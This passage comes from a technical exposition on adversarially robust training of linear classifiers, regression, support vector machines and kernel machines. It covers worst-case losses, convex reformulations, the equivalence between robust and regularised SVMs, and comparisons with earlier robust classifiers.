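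The maximisation is easy because the score is linear and the loss is monotone in the margin. Linearity reduces a search over all the input numbers to a search over one number, the score, which can take any value between w·x + b − ε‖w‖* and w·x + b + ε‖w‖*. Because the loss is monotone, we know which end of this interval is worse.

The squared loss is convex in the score but not monotone. A convex function on an interval is largest at one of the two ends, so comparing the loss at both ends gives the worst case. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) prove in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* that this holds for essentially every convex loss of a linear score.

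The usual derivation of a robust counterpart works when the loss is concave in the disturbance or is the maximum of finitely many concave functions. This includes the hinge loss, because one can maximise each of its two linear pieces separately. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026) point out in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* that the squared loss does not meet this condition. They too avoid the problem by reducing the search to one dimension.

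The reduction stops working when the loss depends on several scores. With three or more classes, a linear model has one weight vector per class, and a disturbance can shrink the correct class y's lead over a rival class k by at most ε times the dual norm of w_y − w_k. Checking each rival in turn still shows exactly whether a disturbance can cause a mistake. But the cross-entropy loss depends on all the leads at once, and a single disturbance usually cannot shrink every lead by its maximum. Inserting the worst case for each lead into the loss therefore gives only an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

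### The convex programs that result

Training with the worst-case hinge loss means minimising the average of [1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) + ε‖w‖*]₊. A solver needs this without kinks, so we introduce a number ξᵢ for each example and one extra number t. The problem becomes the minimisation of (ξ₁ + … + ξₙ)/n subject to

ξᵢ ≥ 0, ξᵢ ≥ 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) + εt, and t ≥ ‖w‖*.

Only the last constraint depends on the norm. For ℓ1 disturbances, it requires every weight to lie between −t and t. For ℓ∞ disturbances, we add a variable u_j for each weight, with −u_j ≤ w_j ≤ u_j, and require the u_j to sum to at most t. In both cases all the constraints are linear, so the problem is a linear program. For ℓ2 disturbances, t ≥ ‖w‖₂ is a second-order cone constraint, which requires the length of a vector to be at most some linear expression. Standard solvers handle both linear and second-order cone programs. With the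 squared loss, the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ cases give quadratic programs instead of linear ones.

We do not need to check the corners of the ℓ∞ ball one by one. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, the linear program has only 61,570 variables, of which 60,000 are the ξᵢ.

A convex problem can still be slow to solve. In *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024) predicted a trait in 504 wheat lines from their whole genomes. CVXPY, a general-purpose convex optimisation package, had not converged after a day. Their method, which alternates between solving a weighted least-squares problem and updating its weights, finished in under five minutes.

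### One gradient step is exact

The fast gradient sign method is a simple attack that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed for neural networks. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeps only the sign of each entry and multiplies by ε:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL).

For a linear classifier with the logistic loss, the gradient with respect to the input is −y·w/(1 + e^m). The denominator is positive, so the fast gradient sign method returns −yε·sign(w), which is the worst ℓ∞ disturbance. In the example it gives (−0.1, 0.1). Projected gradient descent repeats such steps, but for a linear model further steps cannot increase the loss once the first has reached the corner of the ball. Under an ℓ2 limit, the worst disturbance is −yεw/‖w‖₂ rather than the sign step.

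The hinge loss is flat above margin 1, so the method can miss a harmful disturbance there. At x = (0.5, 0.3), the example classifier has margin 1.2, so the loss and its gradient are both zero and the method returns no disturbance. But the disturbance (−0.1, 0.1) would lower the margin to 0.8 and raise the loss to 0.2. Using the gradient of the margin instead of the loss avoids this problem.

Training can still be slow when the inner problem is solved exactly. If one inserts the exact disturbance and runs gradient descent on the weights, the objective keeps the kinks of ‖w‖₁, and the guaranteed error after k steps shrinks only like 1/√k. For the logistic loss, Ribeiro and colleagues replace the norm with an extra variable and a constraint, much as above. The objective is then smooth, and the guaranteed error shrinks like 1/k with projected gradient descent and like 1/k² with an accelerated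 version. To shrink the guaranteed error a hundredfold, the three methods need about 10,000, 100 and 10 times as many steps respectively.

Goodfellow and colleagues also compared the robust logistic loss with L1 regularisation, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the average loss. In the robust loss, the penalty is inside the logarithm and fades when the classifier is confident. (The label multiplies ε‖w‖₁ in their printed formula, so the term has the right sign only for y = +1.) With ε‖w‖₁ = 0.4, the penalty adds 0.15 to the loss at margin 0.7 but only 0.02 at margin 3, whereas L1 regularisation adds the same amount at every margin. If the limit applies instead to the total disturbance of the training set, the penalty moves outside the loss, and the robust problem is equivalent, under mild conditions, to a regularised support vector machine.

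### Linear regression that fits its data exactly

Min-max training of a linear regression without a constant term minimises the average of (|rᵢ| + ε‖w‖*)², where rᵢ = yᵢ − w·xᵢ. Papers call this adversarially trained linear regression, although no approximate attack is involved. Multiplying out the square gives

rᵢ² + 2ε|rᵢ|·‖w‖* + ε²‖w‖*².

The middle term, in which the residual multiplies the size of the weights, explains most of what distinguishes this method from older ones.

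A model interpolates its data if every residual is zero. If there are more weights than training examples and the inputs are linearly independent, infinitely many w interpolate the data. Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) prove that the interpolating w with the smallest dual norm solves the min-max problem if and only if ε is at or below a positive threshold. The threshold is 1/(n·‖α‖∞), where α is the list of n numbers that maximises α₁y₁ + … + αₙyₙ while the norm of α₁x₁ + … + αₙxₙ stays at most 1. Stefansson and colleagues show that if several α qualify, the threshold uses the one with the smallest ‖α‖∞.

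The transition is visible with a single training example. Let x have ℓ2 length 1 and let y = 1. The best w is a multiple a·x, and the square root of the worst-case loss is |1 − a| + ε|a|. Between a = 0 and a = 1 this equals 1 − (1 − ε)a. If ε is below 1, this line falls and the minimum is at a = 1, where the model fits the example exactly. If ε is above 1, the line rises and the minimum is at a = 0.

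Ridge regression, which adds λ‖w‖₂² to the average squared loss, gives a = 1/(1 + λ) on the same example, so it doesn't fit the example exactly for any positive λ. Near a perfect fit the squared residual is almost flat, so shrinking the weights a little barely increases it. The term 2ε|r|·‖w‖* has a kink at r = 0, so even a tiny misfit raises the min-max loss noticeably. In simulations with 60 examples and 200 features, the training error of the min-max solution dropped suddenly to zero at the predicted threshold.

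The solution is w = 0 once ε reaches the norm of y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ divided by |y₁| + … + |yₙ|. The model's output then no longer depends on its input, which is the only way for a linear model to be completely immune to disturbances.

An interpolating model fits the noise in its training data along with the signal, so it may do badly on new points even if it is optimal on the disturbed training points. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) derives a lower bound on the worst-case error of interpolating estimators in general, and takes this as a sign that interpolation can harm robustness. At a test radius ε′, disturbances raise the root-mean-square error of a linear model by at most ε′‖w‖*. Interpolation with the smallest ℓ2 norm keeps this limit low against ℓ2 disturbances, but the model may do badly against ℓ∞ disturbances, for which the limit depends on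 ‖w‖₁. That norm can be √d times as large as ‖w‖₂ for inputs of length d, or 28 times for 784 pixels.

### The resemblance to lasso and ridge regression

The lasso adds λ‖w‖₁ to the average squared loss and tends to set many weights to exactly zero. Min-max training against ℓ∞ disturbances also tends to produce zero weights, because every non-zero weight gives an attacker another input feature to exploit. On a standard dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten measurements each, Ribeiro and colleagues found that the weights changed in almost the same way under both methods as the penalty or the radius grew. Training against ℓ2 disturbances resembled ridge regression, except that all the weights dropped to zero at a finite radius instead of shrinking gradually.

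Under some conditions the solutions coincide. Suppose that every yᵢ is positive, that each input feature averages zero over the training set, and that the solution's dual norm is at most yᵢ/‖xᵢ‖ for every i. No prediction then exceeds its target, so |rᵢ| is just yᵢ − w·xᵢ. When we average, the terms w·xᵢ cancel and the average of |rᵢ| is the average target ȳ, whatever w is. The objective becomes

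average of rᵢ² + 2εȳ‖w‖* + ε²‖w‖*²,

which is the ordinary squared loss plus a penalty that increases with ‖w‖*. With the ℓ1 norm as the dual norm, the lasso has the same solution for some λ, and with the ℓ2 norm ridge regression does. There is no closed formula that converts ε into λ. The conditions are restrictive, but the paper shows that the solutions are also approximately equal when the inputs are symmetrically distributed around zero.

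### Choosing ε without knowing the noise

Suppose yᵢ = w°·xᵢ + eᵢ, where w° is the vector of true weights and eᵢ is random noise. The usual error bound for the lasso requires λ to exceed three times the largest absolute entry of (e₁x₁ + … + eₙxₙ)/n. This threshold doubles if the noise doubles, so the user has to know or estimate the noise level before choosing λ.

For training against ℓ∞ disturbances, Ribeiro and colleagues prove a similar bound under a different condition. The radius ε must exceed three times the largest absolute entry of e₁x₁ + … + eₙxₙ, divided by |e₁| + … + |eₙ|. Doubling the noise doubles both quantities, so the condition does not change. For Gaussian noise and bounded inputs, ε proportional to √(log d / n) is large enough with high probability. The radius does not need to change with the noise level because the middle term acts like a lasso penalty with λ equal to 2ε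 times the average absolute residual. Noisier data have larger residuals, which increase the penalty.

The bound limits the error of the predictions at the undisturbed training inputs, measured against the true values w°·xᵢ. It shrinks like 1/√n in general, and like 1/n if few true weights are non-zero and the features are not too strongly correlated. The recommended ε is a tuning parameter for ordinary prediction and halves whenever n quadruples (for fixed d), so someone who expects disturbances of a fixed size still has to train for that size. For large n, this ε is above the interpolation threshold, so the bound applies to models that do not fit the noise in their training data exactly.

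In practice, Ribeiro and colleagues simulate Gaussian noise and set ε to the 95th percentile of the noise ratio, without the factor of three. On the wheat data, the min-max model with this default ε explained 35 per cent of the variance in new observations, against 38 per cent for a lasso with λ chosen by cross-validation. The difference is well within the uncertainty of either figure. When they disturbed the test inputs of seven other datasets by up to 0.2, the min-max model did better than the lasso on every one. On the abalone data, it explained 18 per cent of the variance, while the lasso did worse than a constant prediction.

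The square-root lasso minimises the square root of the average squared loss plus λ‖w‖₁, and it was already known that λ can be chosen without knowing the noise level. It is also a robust method, but its uncertainty set lets the disturbance budget vary between examples. Stefansson and colleagues describe a family of methods that ranges from giving every example the same budget ε to fixing only the average squared budget, at ε², as the square-root lasso does. With residuals of 0 and 1, ‖w‖* = 1 and ε = 0.1, equal budgets give a worst-case average loss of 0.61. If the attacker can divide the budget between the examples, it spends all of it on the second and the loss is 0.65. Stefansson and colleagues prove that ε can be set without knowing the noise level for every method in the family.

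### Other models with exact solutions

Maurya, Barik and Honorio (2022), in *A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, derive worst disturbances for several other problems, including matrix completion, which fills the gaps in a partly observed table, such as film ratings by many users. If E is the list of errors on the observed entries and the whole disturbance has ℓ2 size at most ε, the worst disturbance is proportional to E, and the worst-case total squared loss is (‖E‖₂ + ε)². On ratings from the Netflix Prize, training with this disturbance lowered the mean squared test error from 4.78 to 3.2.

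They also treat Gaussian graphical models, which describe the dependence between many variables. The part of the loss that a disturbance can affect is a convex quadratic function of the input. For ℓ2 disturbances, finding its maximum reduces to a search over a single number. For ℓ∞ disturbances, they propose a semidefinite program, a convex problem whose unknown is a matrix. But maximising a convex quadratic over a box is NP-hard, so the program cannot always be exact unless P = NP, and its value is safe only as an upper bound.

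Their claim to find the worst disturbance of any two-layer neural network is doubtful for a similar reason. They write the loss as a difference of two convex functions and apply an algorithm they describe as globally convergent. In the literature on such algorithms, this phrase normally means that the method converges from every starting point, but not necessarily to the global optimum.

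## Robust support vector machines and their equivalence with regularisation

A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that combines the hinge loss with a penalty on large weights. In its standard linear form, training minimises

(λ/2)·‖w‖₂² + [1 − m₁]₊ + … + [1 − mₙ]₊,

where mᵢ = yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) is the margin of example i and the user chooses λ. The hinge losses appear here as a sum instead of an average, as is usual for SVMs. The points with score +1 and the points with score −1 form two parallel planes, a distance of 2/‖w‖₂ apart. An example has zero loss only if it lies on or beyond the plane for its own label, so small weights mean a wide gap between the classes. With w = (3, 4) the planes are 0.4 apart, and halving both weights doubles the distance.

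Textbooks explain that the penalty reduces overfitting by limiting the complexity of the classifier. Xu and colleagues offer a different explanation, finding that minimising the worst-case hinge loss over a particular uncertainty set, without an explicit penalty, produces the same penalty.

The result contains c‖w‖₂ instead of the squared norm, but this only changes the scale of the parameter. Suppose a nonzero w̃ solves the standard problem. The gradient of the squared penalty at w̃ is λw̃, and the gradient of c‖w‖₂ is c·w̃/‖w̃‖₂. These are equal if c = λ‖w̃‖₂, and since both problems are convex, w̃ then also solves the problem with c‖w‖₂. For example, if training an SVM with λ = 2 gives weights of length 3, the same weights solve the problem with c = 6. This c is not known before training because it depends on the length of the trained weights.

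### A limit for each example or a limit in total

The earlier formula for the worst-case hinge loss lets every training input move by up to ε at the same time. Xu and colleagues call such an uncertainty set "box-type", because it is a product of separate sets, one for each example. The separate sets can have any shape, including a ball. The alternative is a total budget c, which the disturbances of all the examples share:

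‖δ₁‖ + … + ‖δₙ‖ ≤ c.

With two examples and one input number each, we can draw both sets in the plane with coordinates δ₁ and δ₂. The box-type set is a square and the total-budget set is a diamond. The worst-case sums of hinge losses are

- box-type: [1 − m₁ + ε‖w‖*]₊ + … + [1 − mₙ + ε‖w‖*]₊;
- total budget, if the data are not separable: c‖w‖* + [1 − m₁]₊ + … + [1 − mₙ]₊.

The first formula has the penalty inside every hinge term. The second, which is the norm-regularised SVM, adds it once, outside the hinge terms. The two are equal, with c = nε, when no example has a margin above 1, because the expression inside each hinge is then at least zero even without the penalty, so including the penalty increases the term by the full amount.

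Otherwise they can lead to quite different classifiers. One example has four training inputs, 2, 2, 2 and −1, all labelled +1, and uses the score w·x with no constant term. The table gives the best weight for each kind of limit, with c = 4ε so that the largest total disturbance is the same.

| ε for each example | Best w, box-type | Total budget c | Best w, total budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
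| 0.5 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Box-type training at first increases the weight, because each of the three inputs at 2 could move to 2 − ε, and a weight of 1/(2 − ε) keeps their margin at 1 even then. Under a total budget, the attacker does the most harm by using all of it on the misclassified input at −1, and a larger weight would increase that harm.

Box-type training also fails to single out one classifier when a linear classifier separates the data with every margin above ε‖w‖*. Multiplying w and b by a large enough number then reduces the worst-case loss to zero, and many classifiers can achieve this. Most earlier robust SVMs avoid the problem by also keeping a separate regularisation term.

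The literature often blurs the distinction. In the abstract of his thesis, *Gaussian Robust Classification*, Ginodi (2010) describes the ordinary SVM as equivalent to training against an adversary who may move points within a ball of fixed radius. This is the box-type set, although his first chapter correctly limits the total disturbance. Demontis and colleagues cite the total-budget theorem and then test attacks that may move every malicious sample by up to a fixed distance. The mismatch is mostly harmless, because they use the theorem to choose a norm for the weights, and ‖w‖* appears in both formulas. But a value of c does not give a radius within which each input can safely move.

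### The equivalence theorem and its proof

Theorem 3 of Xu and colleagues, in the published version of 2009, concerns training data that are not separable, which means that no linear classifier gives every example a positive margin. The theorem states that the following two problems are then equivalent:

- minimise over w and b the largest sum of hinge losses that disturbances with ‖δ₁‖ + … + ‖δₙ‖ ≤ c can cause;
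- minimise c‖w‖* + [1 − m₁]₊ + … + [1 − mₙ]₊.

The equivalence holds for any norm on the disturbances, with the dual norm applied to the weights. With ℓ2 disturbances, the result is the standard SVM, up to the change of parameter described above. Bertsimas and Fertis found the same equivalence independently in 2008.

The proof fixes w and b and shows that the two objectives have the same value there. It needs one inequality in each direction.

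The worst-case loss is at least the regularised loss. Since the data are not separable, some example t has a margin of zero or less. The attacker can apply the whole disturbance, of size c, to this example and leave the others unchanged. As we saw for linear models, this can lower the margin of t by exactly c‖w‖*. The hinge loss of t is already positive, so it rises by the same amount. The total is then the sum of the original hinge losses plus c‖w‖*, which is the regularised loss.

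The worst-case loss is also at most the regularised loss. A disturbance δᵢ lowers the margin of example i by at most ‖δᵢ‖·‖w‖*, and the hinge loss never rises by more than the margin falls. The total increase is therefore at most (‖δ₁‖ + … + ‖δₙ‖)·‖w‖*, which is at most c‖w‖*.

The two objectives are thus the same function of w and b, so they have the same minimum and the same solutions. Because the regularised problem is convex and standard software can solve it, an ordinary SVM has both an evaluation guarantee and an optimality guarantee for total-budget disturbances of its training set.

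Only the first inequality uses the condition on the data. Without that condition, the robust and regularised losses can differ. With a single example x = 3 labelled +1, the score w·x with w = 1, and c = 1, the attacker can reduce the margin from 3 to 2, where the hinge loss is still zero. The robust loss is therefore 0, but the regularised loss is 1·|1| + 0 = 1. The solutions also differ, since any w of at least 0.5 makes the robust loss zero, whereas the regularised loss has its minimum at w = 1/3. Adding a second example at −3 with label −1 gives the same result even if the classifier may have a constant b.

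The second inequality holds for all data, so the regularised loss is an upper bound on the robust loss. The first inequality requires only one example with margin at most 1 at the given w and b. The theorem's condition ensures that such an example exists for every classifier, including bad ones that training will never return.

### Other sets that give the same or a better penalty

A more general result in the same paper covers many other uncertainty sets. It uses a set N₀ of disturbances to a single input. This set must contain zero, be bounded and be symmetric, so that it allows as much movement in any direction as in the opposite one. Every norm ball around zero meets these conditions. The set of joint disturbances must contain every case in which one example moves within N₀ and the others are unchanged. It must also lie inside the set of disturbances (α₁δ₁, …, αₙδₙ), where each δᵢ is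 in N₀ and the αᵢ are non-negative and sum to 1. For every such set, the penalty is the largest value of w·δ over δ in N₀.

If N₀ is the ball of radius c, all of these sets lead to the same training problem:

- the disturbances have total size at most c;
- one example, which the attacker chooses, moves by up to c and no other example moves;
- the sum of √(c‖δᵢ‖) over all examples is at most c.

In the drawing with two examples, these are the diamond, a cross formed by its two diagonals, and a star with inward-curving sides. So we cannot tell from the equivalence which kind of disturbance a regularised SVM is meant for. The total budget is also rather unnatural in that it lets a single input move by the whole of c. If n = 1,000 and c = 100, the average disturbance is at most 0.1, but one input may move by 100.

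Choosing the shape of N₀ is a way to design a penalty. Xu and colleagues give the example of photographs under changing background light, where every pixel may change a lot but all of them change by nearly the same amount. Their N₀ contains every δ whose ℓ2 norm is at most c₁ and whose distance from a uniform change in brightness is at most c₂, which is much smaller than c₁. Training is still a second-order cone program. With two pixels, c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0.1, the penalty is 1.41 for the weights (1, 1) but only 0.14 for (1, −1), because a uniform change in brightness doesn't affect the score under the second set of weights. The usual ℓ2 penalty is the same for both.

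The octagonal penalty that Demontis and colleagues propose, (1 − ρ)‖w‖₁ + ρ‖w‖∞, fits the same framework. Multiplied by c, it is the penalty for disturbances with an ℓ∞ part of size up to (1 − ρ)c and an ℓ1 part of size up to ρc. They introduced it because the ℓ∞ penalty, which did best in their spam and PDF tests, leaves almost no weight at zero, and mobile devices need sparse weights to save time and memory.

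### Choosing the budget

Users normally choose the regularisation parameter by cross-validation. If it represents the size of a disturbance, they can also derive it from knowledge about the noise. Xu and colleagues first consider random disturbances with a known joint distribution. The ideal would be a classifier whose total hinge loss stays below the smallest possible level l with probability at least 1 − η, which is called a chance constraint. That problem is generally intractable, but there is a simple approximation:

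1. Simulate the disturbances many times and record the total ‖δ₁‖ + … + ‖δₙ‖ each time.
2. Let c* be the smallest number that the total stays below with probability 1 − η.
3. Train the regularised SVM with c = c*.

With probability at least 1 − η, the disturbances lie within the budget, so the actual loss is at most c*‖w‖* plus the hinge losses on the undisturbed inputs. Training minimises this upper bound.

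Suppose there are 1,000 examples, and the size of each disturbance is independent and uniform between 0 and 0.2. The total averages about 100 and stays below about 103 with probability 0.95. A box-type set that contains all the disturbances with probability 0.95 needs a bound ε on each disturbance very close to 0.2, so it allows a total of almost 200.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the box-type approach is considerably more pessimistic. That is true if most margins are below 1, but the box-type bound can be much tighter than the budget bound for a classifier that gets most examples right with a comfortable margin. With ‖w‖* = 1 and every margin below 1, the box-type bound adds 200 to the loss and the budget adds 103. If 900 of the examples instead have margins above 1.2, their hinge loss stays at zero under any disturbance of size 0.2, so the box-type bound adds at most 20, while the budget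 still adds 103.

The budget is better supported when the disturbances are neutral noise rather than attacks. In an earlier version of their paper, Xu and colleagues cite Trafalis and Gilbert (2007), who found that norm-regularised classifiers often outperform box-type ones in this setting. This makes sense, since random errors rarely push every input in its most harmful direction. The box-type set better describes a spammer who edits each email separately, because nothing forces those edits to share a budget.

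The second approach assumes a prior distribution for the total disturbance. The worst-case loss is linear in c, so its average over the prior is the worst-case loss at the average c. If the total is 50 with probability 0.8 and 200 with probability 0.2, training uses c = 80. This minimises the average worst-case loss but does not guarantee protection if the total is 200.

Xu and colleagues also suggest splitting the training set into two equal halves, treating one as a disturbed copy of the other, and using the differences between them to choose a suitable norm and c. However, these differences measure natural variation in the data, which may have little to do with the disturbances an attacker would choose.

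### Earlier robust classifiers

Several robust linear classifiers predate the equivalence theorem, and most use the box-type idea. They differ in what they allow to vary and in what their solutions guarantee.

Bhattacharyya, Shivaswamy and Smola (2004), in *A Second Order Cone programming Formulation for Classifying Missing Data*, replace each training input with a normal distribution. This suits data with missing values, because one can estimate a missing value and also state how uncertain the estimate is. Shivaswamy, Bhattacharyya and Smola (2006), in *Second Order Cone Programming Approaches for Handling Missing and Uncertain Data*, extend the method to any distribution with a given mean x̄ᵢ and covariance matrix Σᵢ. They require each input to satisfy its margin constraint with at least a chosen probability p, even under the least favourable distribution. The constraint becomes

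yᵢ(w·x̄ᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ + γ·√(w·Σᵢw), with γ = √(p/(1 − p)),

where ξᵢ is the hinge loss that training then tries to keep small. (The paper prints the required probability as 1 − κ, but its formula for γ is right only if the probability is κ.) For normal distributions the form is the same, but γ is the p-quantile of the standard normal distribution. With p = 0.9, γ is 3 in the general case and 1.28 in the normal case. If w = (1, 1), the first input number is certain and the second has a standard deviation of 0.5, the margin at the mean must be higher by 1.5 or 0.64 respectively.

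The constraint requires every point in an ellipsoid around x̄ᵢ to have a margin of at least 1 − ξᵢ. If every Σᵢ is the identity matrix, the ellipsoids are balls of radius γ, and the penalty is the box-type term with ε = γ and the ℓ2 norm. The guarantee applies to each example separately, so with p = 0.9, up to a tenth of the examples may miss their constraints on average. If ξᵢ is above 1, the required margin is negative, so example i may be on the wrong side of the decision boundary even when it meets its constraint. In experiments on real datasets, the method gave better predictions than filling in the missing values and then training as usual.

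Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, study an attacker who sets K features of each input to zero, for instance by removing words from an email. The worst choice is easy to find, since each feature j contributes y·w_j·x_j to the margin and the attacker removes the K largest contributions. If the contributions are 0.9, 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, the margin is 1.3. Deleting one feature lowers it to 0.4, and deleting two lowers it to −0.1. The sum of the K largest contributions is also the minimum of

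K·z + v₁ + … + v_d, subject to v_j ≥ 0 and z + v_j ≥ y·w_j·x_j for every j.

In the example with K = 2, z = 0.5 and v₁ = 0.4 give 1.4, the sum of 0.9 and 0.5. The inner problem is now a minimisation, so it merges with the outer one into a single quadratic program with about n·d variables, whereas an ordinary SVM has n + d.

Globerson and Roweis also consider a weaker attacker, who must delete the same K features from every input. The worst-case loss is still convex in w, but it is harder to compute because the inner maximisation no longer splits into a separate problem for each example. There seems to be no efficient way to solve it, and with 57 features and K = 10, an exhaustive search would have to compare about 43 billion sets of features. Computing the worst-case loss exactly can therefore be impractical even when the model is linear and the outer problem is convex.

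In *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification*, Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues (2002) take the mean and covariance matrix of each class as given. They minimise the largest error probability over all distributions with those means and covariances, rather than over disturbances of individual examples. Their method relies on a version of Chebyshev's inequality, by which a random quantity falls at least k standard deviations below its mean with probability at most 1/(1 + k²). The best linear rule places its boundary k standard deviations from each class mean, with k as large as possible. If the mean scores of the classes are 4 apart and both standard deviations are 1, then k = 2, and the error rate in each class is at most 20 per cent. For normal distributions it would be 2.3 per cent.

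| Classifier | What may vary | Training problem | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanckriet and colleagues | distribution of each class, with fixed mean and covariance | second-order cone program | bound on the error rate in each class |
| Bhattacharyya and colleagues | each input, with a normal distribution | second-order cone program | each margin constraint holds with a chosen probability |
| Shivaswamy and colleagues | each input, with any distribution of fixed mean and covariance | second-order cone program | the same, for the least favourable distribution |
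| Globerson and Roweis | K features of each input set to zero | quadratic program | exact worst-case hinge loss on the training inputs |
| Xu and colleagues | all inputs together, within a total budget | norm-regularised SVM | exact worst-case hinge loss on non-separable training inputs |

A single-author 2004 paper by Bhattacharyya had already related a box-type problem to the regularised SVM. Xu and colleagues object that the paper's loss function is not an upper bound on the 0-1 loss, so a small loss does not limit the number of mistakes.

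### How much the guarantee is worth

If real disturbances are larger than the uncertainty set allows, the solution may no longer be the best robust model. Suppose classifier A has hinge losses that sum to 10 and ‖w‖* = 5, while B has hinge losses that sum to 14 and ‖w‖* = 2. With a budget of c = 1, A is better, with a worst-case loss of 15 against 16. With c = 3, B is better, at 20 against 25. For linear models, the effect of larger disturbances is easy to calculate by inserting the larger c into the same formula, but this does not work for disturbances of a kind that nobody foresaw.

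The set can also include changes that an attacker would not make. When Demontis and colleagues attacked detectors of malicious PDF files, they only added keywords, since removing one could break the file. Such an attack can lower the score only through features with negative weights. The set of possible changes is therefore not symmetric and does not meet the condition of the general theorem, and a penalty on all the weights also guards against changes that never occur. Demontis and colleagues found that the octagonal SVM withstood attacks on these files better than the standard SVM, although its weights were less evenly spread, and they attribute this to the one-sided attack.

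Even with the right uncertainty set, the best linear model may be poor. For example, if the inputs are −1, 0 and 1 with labels +1, −1 and +1, the smallest possible sum of hinge losses is 2, which the classifier with w = 0 and b = 1 achieves. Disturbances don't affect this classifier because its output doesn't depend on the input, so it is also the optimal robust linear model for every ε and every c. But it misclassifies one of the three examples. The nonlinear rule that predicts +1 whenever |x| exceeds 0.5 and −1 otherwise classifies all three correctly, even under any disturbance smaller than 0.5.

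Globerson and Roweis trained a robust classifier on 50 emails from one author's mailbox, where 40 per cent of the messages were spam, and then deleted features from the test emails. The classifier made fewer mistakes than an ordinary SVM for up to 20 deletions. Beyond that, both approached the error rate of a filter that calls every email legitimate. Globerson and Roweis had chosen K, the number of deletions assumed in training, separately for each number of test deletions, using held-out emails with the same damage, so a badly chosen uncertainty set is unlikely to be the main reason for this decline.

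*Minimax Probability Machine*, an earlier account of the method based on class means and covariances, gives the clearest figures on guarantees. Lanckriet, Bhattacharyya and colleagues trained on 90 per cent of each dataset, tested on the rest, and averaged the results over 50 random splits. The uncertainty set is a set of distributions rather than a norm ball around each input, but the training problem is convex and no linear rule can have a higher guaranteed accuracy.

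| Dataset | Guaranteed accuracy | Test accuracy | Test accuracy of a linear SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 84.4% | 97.2% | 92.6% |
| Twonorm (artificial) | 80.2% | 96.0% | 95.6% |
| Ionosphere | 63.3% | 85.4% | 87.8% |
| Sonar | 62.4% | 75.1% | 75.9% |
| Pima diabetes | 31.2% | 73.8% | 70.1% |

The test accuracy was above the guaranteed level on all five datasets, but for the Pima diabetes data the guarantee was only 31.2 per cent, which is worse than random guessing. This guarantee corresponds to a boundary only about 0.67 standard deviations from each class mean. For normal distributions, the same boundary would classify 75 per cent of inputs correctly, which is close to the test result. The guarantee is therefore low mostly because it must hold for every distribution with the same means and covariances, including the least favourable. It also treats the estimated means and covariances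 as exact, and Lanckriet and colleagues leave the effect of estimation errors to later work.

They repeated the experiment with a nonlinear version of the method, which draws a linear boundary after transforming the inputs. On the sonar data, the nonlinear version raised the guaranteed accuracy from 62.4 to 87.1 per cent and the test accuracy from 75.1 to 89.8 per cent. On the diabetes data, the richer class of boundaries hardly helped, raising the guaranteed accuracy only to 33.0 per cent.

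## Kernel machines, where the worst disturbance is already hard to find

A kernel machine is a linear model of transformed inputs. For example, the score 2x² − 1 is linear in the transformed input φ(x) = (1, √2·x, x²), with weights (−1, 0, 2). It gives a margin of 1 to each of the three inputs that no linear classifier could separate, −1, 0 and 1 with labels +1, −1 and +1. A kernel machine's worst-case loss is still convex in the parameters, but in general nobody can compute that loss efficiently, so only one of the two premises of the convex argument holds.

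### Kernels, features and the norm of a function

The function φ is called a feature map, and the kernel k(x, x′) is the inner product of φ(x) and φ(x′). In the example, the kernel equals (1 + xx′)², which we can compute without writing down the features. Avoiding that step matters more for the Gaussian kernel, k(x, x′) = e^(−γ‖x − x′‖₂²), which has infinitely many features. The Gaussian kernel equals 1 when the two inputs are equal and falls towards zero as they move apart, faster if γ is larger.

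Kernel ridge regression minimises the average squared loss plus λ‖f‖², and kernel support vector machines and kernel logistic regression do the same with the hinge and logistic losses. The representer theorem shows that the best function for such a problem has the form

f(x) = α₁·k(x, x₁) + … + αₙ·k(x, xₙ),

so training only has to choose n numbers. The norm ‖f‖ is the ℓ2 length of the weight vector in feature space, √5 in the example. One can compute it from kernel values alone, since ‖f‖² is the sum of αᵢαⱼ·k(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs of training inputs. It also limits how fast the score can change:

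|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖·‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖.

### Convex in the function, not concave in the input

At any fixed input x + δ, the score is linear in f, so a convex loss is convex in f, and so is its maximum over δ. But the score is nonlinear in δ, so the effect of the disturbance no longer reduces to the single number w·δ.

Take the Gaussian kernel with γ = 4, a training input x = 0 with label +1, and the score

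f(x) = k(x, 0) − k(x, 1) − 2k(x, −1.5).

The score at x = 0 is 0.98 and falls slightly to the right, so a search that follows the slope down in small steps ends near x = 1, where the score is −0.98 and any small move raises it. If disturbances may have size up to 1.5, the worst is −1.5, which gives a score of −2. The search finds a hinge loss of 1.98, but the true worst case is 3.

In high dimensions, trying more starting points may not be enough to find the worst disturbance. With the kernel (1 + x·x′)², the score can be any quadratic function of the input. Finding the worst disturbance then means maximising or minimising a quadratic, which is tractable over a single ℓ2 ball but NP-hard in general over an ℓ∞ ball.

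Part of the optimality argument still holds when the search is imperfect. Any permitted disturbance, even one far from the worst, gives a convex lower bound on the worst-case loss, so the cutting-plane method can still prove, for example, that no function has a worst-case loss below 0.30. But it has no upper bound on the worst-case loss of the function it has found. If the highest loss the search finds for that function is 0.31, the true worst-case loss may be 0.31 or 0.9.

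### Why one study calls the problem convex and another non-convex

Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, state that min-max training against input disturbances is convex in f. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, call it a challenging non-convex problem. The exact training objective is convex in f whenever the loss is convex, so the first statement is correct. The second is correct about the search for δ, and also about the first approximation that Yadav and colleagues derive. They replace the worst-case loss with the estimate

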